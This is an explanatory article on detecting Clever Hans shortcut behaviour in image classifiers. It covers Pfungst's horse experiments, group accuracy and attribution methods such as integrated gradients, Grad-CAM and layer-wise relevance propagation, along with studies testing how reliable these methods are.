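# Attribution and relevance analysis for detecting Clever Hans behaviour in classifiers

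## What is Clever Hans behaviour, and why do test scores miss it?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "horse" or "car". It shows Clever Hans behaviour when its answers are correct but depend on a feature with no valid link to the task. The feature might be a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, a marker that one hospital puts on its X-rays, or the grass that usually surrounds a cow. Such a classifier can pass its routine tests and then fail in use because the new images lack the tag or the grass. Researchers have developed methods for examining a trained model to find which features its answers depend on, and for editing the model once they find a bad one.

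### The horse

The term comes from Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. His owner, Mr von Osten, asked a question, and Hans tapped out the answer with his right forefoot. *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* (Beran, 2012) recounts that some of the leading experts on animal behaviour at first accepted the performance as genuine.

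In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported tests that controlled who knew the answer. Experimenters showed Hans number cards. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When nobody present could see the card, he was right in 8% of 49. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated the tests knowing both numbers, he got 29 of 31.

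So Hans needed something from the questioner, and tests with large blinders showed that he needed to see it. He was right in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. The cue was the questioner's posture. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unintentionally jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst then produced the cue on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and held still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times.

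Watching Hans answer correctly, however often, could not show how he did it, because the right answer always coincided with a cue in the questioner's posture. The experimenters therefore varied the cue while keeping the question the same. Hans answered incorrectly when they removed the cue, and when they gave it at the wrong moment, his answer followed the cue. Both tests can be applied to classifiers almost unchanged, except that a classifier's cues come from the data instead of a questioner.

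### What a classifier computes

Most of the classifiers at issue are neural networks. An image enters the network as a list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels, and passes through a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total:

$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

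Here $a_i$ are the incoming numbers, $w_{ij}$ the weights, $b_j$ a constant and $\rho$ the function, which might replace negative totals with zero. A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for one input. The last layer produces an output score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Training runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights in many small steps so that the scores agree better with the labels.

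A neural network classifier can be split in two at any layer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the first part as a feature extractor, which turns pixels into activations, and the second as a head, which turns activations into scores. The split matters because a feature can be present in the activations without affecting the scores.

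The training procedure doesn't specify which features a model should use. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) bases its definitions on this gap. For any task, some input features are relevant to solving it in the intended way, and a correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious. A spurious correlation is a property of the data and does no harm until a model bases its decisions on it. The feature that the model then relies on is a shortcut, which predicts the label in the available data but not in general. An artefact is a shortcut introduced when the data was made, such as a watermark, a tag, a ruler or a border.

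Some shortcuts come from real correlations rather than artefacts of the dataset. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so even a representative sample of photographs will contain that correlation. Whether the water counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. No program can therefore confirm Clever Hans behaviour by itself. It can at most report which features a prediction rests on, and a person who understands the task has to judge whether those features are relevant.

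### How a bad rule scores 98%

Suppose someone collects 500 photographs of horses and 500 of cars. A photographer who specialises in horses supplied 490 of the horse pictures and stamped a tag in the corner of each. By chance, 10 of the car pictures carry the same tag. The rule "tag means horse, no tag means car" doesn't use the animal or the vehicle at all.

| Group | Photographs | Answer under the tag rule | Accuracy |
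|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 490 | horse | 100% |
| Horse without tag | 10 | car | 0% |
| Car with tag | 10 | horse | 0% |
| Car without tag | 490 | car | 100% |

The rule gets 980 of 1,000 photographs right, an accuracy of 98%.

Machine learning researchers usually set aside a random part of the data before training and score the model on this held-out part. This works well for detecting memorisation, since a network that has only stored its training photographs will do badly on new ones. But it does not detect reliance on the tag, because a random split leaves tagged horses and untagged cars in both parts in roughly the same proportions, and the rule therefore scores about 98% on the held-out photographs too. More data from the same source would not help either.

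In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a small network they trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three also work on held-out images from the same source, so a high test score doesn't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

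Training can settle on the tag even when the horse is also in the picture, partly because the tag is easier to learn. A tag is nearly the same patch of pixels every time, while horses vary in pose, colour and distance. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that once the network uses the shortcut to fit most examples confidently, their contribution to the training error flattens out, and little pressure remains to learn anything else. The network then overfits the few exceptions. A large network could therefore reach 100% on its training photographs, including the untagged horses, and still follow the tag on new ones.

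Test scores can also favour the wrong model. A rival classifier might respond to the shape of the horse and get 97% right whether or not the tag is there. On held-out data it would score one point below the tag rule, so anyone choosing by test score would discard it. Equal scores also don't show that two models use the same features. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) compared two networks that both reached strong accuracy at recognising glasses and found that they relied on different features, including quite distinct spurious ones.

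### Group accuracy and disambiguating data

Group accuracy, which the table already shows, remedies this. It is accuracy computed separately for each combination of class and shortcut, here the four rows. One then reports the average over the groups or the worst of them. For the tag rule, the average group accuracy is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%, and the worst group accuracy is 0%. The average gives the 10 tagged cars as much weight as the 490 untagged ones. With equal numbers of horses and cars, 50% is also what the rule would score wherever the tag is equally common on both, including places where nobody uses tags. The worst group accuracy shows failures that the average can hide. A classifier that gets every tagged car wrong and everything else right has an average of 75% but a worst group accuracy of 0%.

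Only the 20 photographs in the middle rows can distinguish the tag rule from a perfect classifier, because the two give identical answers on the other 980. These 20 are disambiguating data, meaning examples in which the shortcut predicts a different label from the true one.

*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, turns this into a statistical test. It takes texts that contain a suspected cue but whose correct label contradicts it, and checks whether the model predicts the cue's label more often than when the cue is absent. Applied to the photographs, the test would compare how often the model classifies tagged and untagged cars as horses. Under the tag rule, the rates are 100% and 0%.

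If the test set has no examples that separate the shortcut from the correct answer, one can often make them. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment with pictures of dogs, ships and automobiles in which a small patch served as a shortcut for "dog". When the same patch is pasted onto test pictures of ships, a model that has learned the shortcut tends to classify them as dogs. As in the test of Hans, the cue is paired with a wrong answer to see whether the model follows it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar test of a real-world horse classifier, in which a tag was added to a picture of a car.

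Group accuracy has two practical weaknesses, the first of which is sample size. Delzer and Bender built several test cases with the same proportions as the table. With 800 images for training and 200 for validation, each of the small groups had 8 training images and 2 validation images. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a poor basis for choosing between models. Delzer and Bender consider this scarcity a significant obstacle to using such models where safety matters.

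The other, more basic weakness is that group accuracy can be computed only if somebody has noticed the tags and recorded which photographs have them. If nobody has thought of a shortcut, there are no groups to compare, so this check cannot cast doubt on the 98%.

### Present, encoded, used

Claims about shortcuts often confuse three questions. The first is whether the feature is present in the data and correlates with the label. We can check this without a model by counting photographs, and 490 of the 500 tagged ones show horses. The second is whether the model encodes the feature, meaning that we can recover it from the activations. The common test is a probe, a small extra classifier trained to predict "tag" or "no tag" from the activations of one layer. The third, which determines whether the feature is a shortcut, is whether the model uses it, meaning that the prediction would change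 if only the feature changed.

A network may not use a feature even if it predicts the class. In the stars-and-moons data, location predicted the class, but Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, would prevent it from using that shortcut.

A network can also encode a feature without using it, and wrongly assuming that it uses the feature is an easier mistake to make. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three whole numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has three internal units, which compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is the value of the middle unit. A probe would recover $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit and $k$ perfectly from the third, yet setting both units to zero would not change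 any output. The output does depend on $k$, but through the middle unit. Finding a feature encoded in part of a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses that particular encoding.

Trained networks show the same gap. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations and measured how its word predictions changed. High probe accuracy for a property did not mean that the model used it. But the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which altering the activations using a probe improved a model's results on grammatical number agreement, which suggests that the model did use what the probe had found. For images, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) write in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it is unclear how to establish that a model uses a protected characteristic.

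The natural way to test whether a classifier uses a feature is to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two ways this test can go wrong when the change is made to a model's activations. Some of the information may survive the removal, or the removal may damage other features, so that the prediction changes for an unrelated reason. Pfungst ran into the first problem when he tested Hans with blinders. Von Osten at first supplied small ones, and in more than a third of those tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge. Von Osten counted the doubtful cases as "not seen", which made Hans appear to be right about half the time without any visual cue. Tests with large blinders showed that he did need one. They also addressed the second problem, because Hans still answered well while wearing the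 large blinders when he could see the questioner.

Pfungst noticed the head movement by watching von Osten closely before he tested it. People who saw Pfungst work with the horse and did not know what to look for never noticed the movements.

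## How does a heatmap show what a classifier used?

A heatmap helps narrow down which cue a classifier used. It displays a score, called an attribution, for how much each pixel of an image contributed to one prediction. People can then notice a bright patch over a copyright tag even if they hadn't suspected the tag.

Some methods score a pixel by sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the pixel changed. Others score it by contribution, which is how much of the output came from the pixel. A network small enough to work by hand shows why the difference matters. Let $x_1$ measure how much horse shape a photograph contains and $x_2$ how strong the tag is. The network has two hidden units and adds them up to get its score for "horse":

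$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 3x_2), \qquad f = h_1 + h_2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A photograph with a horse and a strong tag, $x = (1, 2)$, gives $h_1 = 3$, $h_2 = 7$ and a score of 10. The same horse without the tag, $x = (1, 0)$, gives $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 1$ and a score of 2.

### Gradients

The simplest heatmap draws the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. There, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights. The saliency of pixel $p$ for class $c$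 is

$$M_p = \max_q \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{p,q}} \right|$$

where $S_c$ is the class score and $q$ runs over the pixel's colour channels. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. It answers the question of which pixels need the smallest change to move the score the most.

In the small network, the gradient is (2, 4) for both photographs. It correctly measures sensitivity, since one more unit of tag would add 4 to either score. But the second photograph has no tag, so the tag can't have produced any of its score of 2.

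Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects this:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The scores are now (2, 8) for the tagged horse and (2, 0) for the untagged one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe this product as a reasonable starting point, because people who debug linear models already look at each coefficient times its feature's value. It is the amount each pixel would contribute if the network were linear, with the slope it has at this image.

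Lapuschkin and colleagues found the same difference in a network trained to play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The gradient was largest around the ball, in the places where moving the ball would change the network's output most. Contribution maps, computed with the LRP method described below, highlighted the ball itself. Later in training they also highlighted the tunnel that the network had learned to dig through the bricks, but the gradient maps never highlighted it. Some of these researchers invented LRP, so the comparison isn't neutral, but the result is what we would expect from the definitions.

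### Integrated gradients

Gradient times input fails where the network's output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The same could happen when a classifier relies on a tag in a photograph. If the tag has already pushed the score to its ceiling, small changes to the tag don't affect the score, so the tag gets no credit.

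Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any evidence. For photographs this is usually an all-black image, for which the score is near zero. The method moves from the baseline to the image in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

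In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the input the full score of 1. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, so the map shows how the difference between the classifier's outputs for this image and the baseline is divided among the pixels. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

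The case for this formula rests more on axioms than on experiments. Sundararajan and colleagues require, for instance, that if an image and its baseline differ in only one feature and get different scores, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. They also prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the result still depends on assumptions. The attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for any black pixel, so black lettering on a tag would score zero even if the network relied on it.

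### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM computes its scores near the end of the network instead of at the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a set of feature maps, which are small grids that record how strongly one feature appears at each location. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first compute a weight for each map $A^k$ by averaging the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the map's $Z$ cells. They then add up the maps with those weights and drop the negative values:

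$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

If one feature map responds to lettering, is active in the bottom-left cell, and has a positive weight for "horse", the heatmap for "horse" tends to be bright at the bottom left. The heatmap shows which regions hold features that raise the score of this class. The ReLU sets negative values to zero because those cells probably belong to other classes in the picture.

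The maps are coarse, measuring 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so a small tag and the ground beside it can fall into the same cell. In one of their tests of Grad-CAM, they used its maps to draw boxes around objects, and its error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for gradient saliency. That test is useful for people who want to locate objects, but it is a poor test of whether a map can reveal a shortcut, because an accurate map of a classifier that uses the tag would highlight the tag instead of the horse.

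### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call these shares relevance. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, it contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to that unit. The basic rule divides the relevance of unit $j$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

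$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

For the tagged horse, the output has relevance 10. The hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ contributed 3 and 7 to it, so they receive 3 and 7. The shape contributed 1 to each hidden unit, so it receives 1 + 1 = 2. The tag contributed 2 to $h_1$ and 6 to $h_2$, so it receives 2 + 6 = 8. For the untagged horse, the tag contributes nothing to either hidden unit, so the shape receives the whole score of 2.

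On the untagged photograph, the tag has a gradient of 4 because adding one would change the score, but a relevance of 0 because there is no tag in the image to contribute to it. Contribution maps can therefore reveal a tag used as a shortcut only on images that have one.

At every layer in the example, the relevances add up to the output score (10, then 3 + 7, then 2 + 8). This is conservation of relevance:

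$$\sum_p R_p = \dots = \sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = \dots = f(x)$$

Conservation lets a reader treat the heatmap as a division of the score among the pixels, but it doesn't make the heatmap meaningful by itself. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which the score is divided in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The shares would add up, but they would all have the same sign, so evidence against "horse" would look like evidence for it. For this reason, they define LRP as a set of constraints, which several rules can satisfy.

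The basic rule adds little to the methods above. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants $b_j$ added to each unit's total), it is exactly equal to gradient times input, and both give (2, 8) here. With bias terms, conservation holds only approximately, because some of the relevance goes to the bias. In an extreme case, the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the hidden unit outputs zero, so the whole output comes from the bias and the input gets no relevance.

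A more practical problem arises when the contributions to a unit nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has relevance 1 and two inputs, which contribute +10 and −9.9. The rule divides by their sum, 0.1, so the inputs receive +100 and −99. A heatmap built from such numbers is mostly noise. The epsilon rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as the sum, to the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)} \, R_j$$

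This keeps the shares bounded, at the cost of absorbing some relevance. The gamma rule strengthens the positive contributions instead. It replaces each weight $w_{ij}$ with $w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+$, where $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)} \, R_j$$

The positive contributions then outweigh the negative ones more clearly, the denominator moves away from zero, and no relevance is lost. An older alternative from Bach and colleagues, the alpha-beta rule, divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, with factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that add up to 1. When $\gamma$ is very large, the gamma rule approaches the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. For the unit with nearly cancelling inputs, the rules give:

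| Rule | Input contributing +10 | Input contributing −9.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 | −99 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 9.09 | −9 | 0.09 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.98 | −0.98 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers often mix the rules within one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, describes heatmaps of tissue images computed with the epsilon rule in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

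Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different heatmaps for two networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose one network computes $x_1 + x_2$ directly and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, which is equal when neither input is negative. At $x = (1, 1)$, both output 2. Under the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the first network gives the shape ($x_1$) and the tag ($x_2$) a relevance of 1 each, while the second gives the shape 4/3 and the tag 2/3. This difference may be acceptable if the question is how a network computes its answer. But whether a classifier relies on a tag depends only on how its answers change with the tag, and the answers of these two networks change in the same way.

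### The tag in the horse photographs

The best-known shortcut that LRP has uncovered was in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of many small image patches as a long list of numbers, then applies a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and then trained further on PASCAL VOC images.

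The Fisher vector classifier and the network were almost equally good at ranking photographs with a horse above those without, as measured by their average precision of 80.45% and 81.60%. In the heatmaps, the network's relevance fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated in the bottom-left corner, where a closer look at the photograph revealed a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues later counted such tags on about a fifth of the benchmark's horse images. They say the tags had gone undetected for almost a decade.

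The Fisher vector classifier also relied on context to recognise boats, though here the context was a natural background rather than an artefact. Its average precision for boats was 70.88%, about six points below the network's, but most of the relevance lay on the water below the boat. Given a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane". To measure reliance on context over many images, Bach and colleagues divided the average relevance of the pixels outside each object's annotated bounding box by the average inside it. The Fisher vector classifier's ratio was generally higher than the network's, and it was particularly high for boats and aeroplanes.

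Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to training data, since the network had already learned classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" from ImageNet. They also attribute it to how the Fisher vector classifier divides each image into areas and describes each one separately, which makes it easy to put weight on whatever appears at the bottom of the picture. The difference therefore doesn't show that deep networks avoid shortcuts while older classifiers use them.

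### Cutting the tag out and pasting it on a car

A bright corner in a heatmap is good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the tag, but it does not establish this. The heatmap depends on the LRP rule used to compute it, as the table of rules shows. Bach and colleagues chose the epsilon rule for the Fisher vector classifier because it gave the best heatmaps in their tests, although it violates conservation.

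A classifier can also rely on a feature that gets a low attribution score. Suppose a classifier needs both a horse shape, $x_1$, and a tag, $x_2$, and its output is the smaller of the two, $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Sundararajan and colleagues work out this function for the input (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the shape and none to the tag. Yet removing the tag would lower the output from 1 to 0, so attribution can't replace an experiment that tests the effect of removing a feature.

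Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, and the heat in the corner vanished while the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The neural network's prediction and heatmap barely changed. The researchers also added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the Fisher vector classifier had correctly judged not to show a horse. After this change, the classifier detected a horse.

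These edits establish that the classifier relied on the tag because they change nothing else in the picture. Removing the tag shows that the classifier needed it to recognise that horse. Adding it to the car picture shows that the tag can produce the answer "horse" where there is no horse, as Pfungst's deliberate cue produced 14 taps for 3 plus 4. The meadow was in both versions of the car picture, so it can't explain the change, but it may have raised the "horse" score enough for the tag to change the answer. The same tag on a picture of a car in a street might not have been enough.

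An edit can also lower a score because the edited image is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection to a common test of heatmaps, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels with noise and measures how fast the prediction score falls. The objection is weaker when the edit cuts out the tag, because most horse photographs in the benchmark have no tag. The network's answer also stayed steady after the edit, which suggests that the edit did not damage the image of the horse.

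Lapuschkin and colleagues demonstrate the interventions on example images and do not count how many tagged horse images the classifier would stop recognising. The average heatmap for the class is also bright in the bottom-left corner, which suggests that the classifier generally relied on the tag. However, the tag can't account for most of the classifier's success on horses, because about four-fifths of the horse images don't have one. Many of those images come from show-jumping events, where the hurdles supplied much of the evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues also found this pattern when they clustered the horse heatmaps.

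## When does a heatmap mislead about a shortcut?

A heatmap can highlight a feature that the classifier hardly uses, and it can fail to reveal a real shortcut. The tag in the horse photographs was an easy case because it was a small, sharp object that researchers could cut out and paste elsewhere. To test how reliable heatmaps are in general, researchers have scrambled networks and built classifiers with known shortcuts.

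### Heatmaps of a scrambled network

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a heatmap must depend on them to reveal a shortcut. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, working back from the last layer to the first, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it fitted more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

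Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. It is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU in the backward pass, which produces crisp and attractive maps. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM, failed too.

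When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network's layers, the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps of a bird photograph still showed the bird. However, the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero when the signs were taken into account. The outline survives because both methods multiply gradients by the input, so even random gradients produce a map that looks like a bird. The same applies to LRP with the epsilon rule, which is closely related to gradient times input.

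Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. A copyright tag consists largely of sharp edges, so a heatmap method that behaves like an edge detector would highlight the tag whether or not the classifier used it.

Defenders of the failed methods object more to the test's design than to its principle. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained and a random network could produce similar maps even if the method worked. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks would differ. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation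 passed this test, highlighting both photographs for a random network but only the relevant one for the trained network.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that includes inventors of LRP, raises two further objections. First, the usual similarity measure favours noise, so a method that returned random numbers would get an excellent score. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. The paper also compares attribution scores with how the prediction changes when blurred patches cover parts of the image. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better on this test than gradients, gradient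 times input and integrated gradients.

These replies are good reasons not to rank methods by the randomisation test alone. But the argument about lower layers doesn't apply to the last stage of the test, where every layer is random and Guided Backpropagation's maps still hardly changed. Passing the test doesn't establish much either. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to tell the existing methods apart.

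### A watermark that carries no information

A method can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong thing. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps distinguish a watermark that a classifier relies on from one that is merely conspicuous. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so it was a usable shortcut. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five random starting points.

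The table shows the average AUROC, which is the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture.

| Watermarks in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: equally on both | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Equally on both | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| None | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks in the first row had learned the shortcut, since they did much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the label. Those in the second row did about equally well in all conditions. If heatmaps show what a network relies on, the watermark should be much brighter in the heatmaps of the first-row networks.

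Clark and colleagues computed maps with integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients), an older backward-pass method called Deconvolution, and LRP with the epsilon and alpha-beta rules. They summarised each map by the relative importance of the watermarked area:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{average absolute score of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average absolute score of all pixels}}$$

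This ratio was typically around 2 for all three groups of networks on pictures with a watermark, and around 1 on the same pictures without it. For the first two groups, the presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 61% to 70% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut accounted for only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the highest scores in networks trained without any watermarks.

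Reversing the brightness scale, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, changed the result for some methods. The pictures contained the same information, and networks trained on them performed about as well. But the pale watermark now lowered the ratio with Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule, and with integrated gradients in two of the three groups. This fits the formulas, since these methods effectively multiply by the pixel's value, and the pale pixels now had low values. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still gave the watermark extra importance.

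A second experiment used lightness as the shortcut. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. Networks trained on these data scored 96.8% on similar pictures but 64.3% when dark and bright pictures were equally common in both classes. The researchers stored each picture as hue, lightness and saturation, which let them measure the share of importance assigned to lightness. For every method except Deconvolution, that share was higher for bright pictures than for dark ones, regardless of how the network was trained.

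The study was limited to one type of convolutional network and default settings for the attribution methods. It also took absolute values, which discards the difference between evidence for "dog" and evidence against it. That could matter, since Binder and colleagues cite work in which integrated gradients passes the randomisation test when signs are kept. Watermarks also had some effect on the networks trained without them. Those networks' score fell from 89.8% to 84.7% on the data with watermarks mostly on dogs, so some attribution to the watermark was justified.

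A heatmap can highlight a shortcut even when the classifier doesn't rely on it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Some classifiers relied on a tag that the researchers had added, while others demonstrably did not. The researchers scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dogs, the gradient maps scored 0.71 for the classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that didn't.

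The tag's conspicuousness probably doesn't fully explain the heatmaps for the horse photographs, because the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was bright at the tag and the neural network's was not. The two classifiers differ in design, though, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the edits to the photographs.

### A feature that cancels noise

A heatmap can also highlight a feature that the classifier does use, but not as a shortcut. Suppose $z$ is 1 for a horse and −1 for a car. A measurement of shape, $x_1$, would equal $z$ if glare didn't disturb it by an amount $\eta$. Another measurement, $x_2$, comes from an empty patch of sky and records only the glare, which is equally common in both classes:

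$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

The sky patch alone can't distinguish horses from cars, but subtracting its value from the shape input makes the classifier perfect. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. For a horse with a glare of 3, the inputs are (4, 3) and the score is 1. The gradient is (1, −1), so gradient times input gives (4, −3). The sky patch therefore receives three-quarters as much attribution as the shape, with the opposite sign.

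Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out a more general case, in which both measurements contain noise. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

Wilming and colleagues show that gradients, integrated gradients and several other popular methods give the suppressor a non-zero score. Looking only at the highest scores doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be larger than the informative feature's. It is about 1.01 times as large when the correlation is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5, and it can be more than twice as large in other cases.

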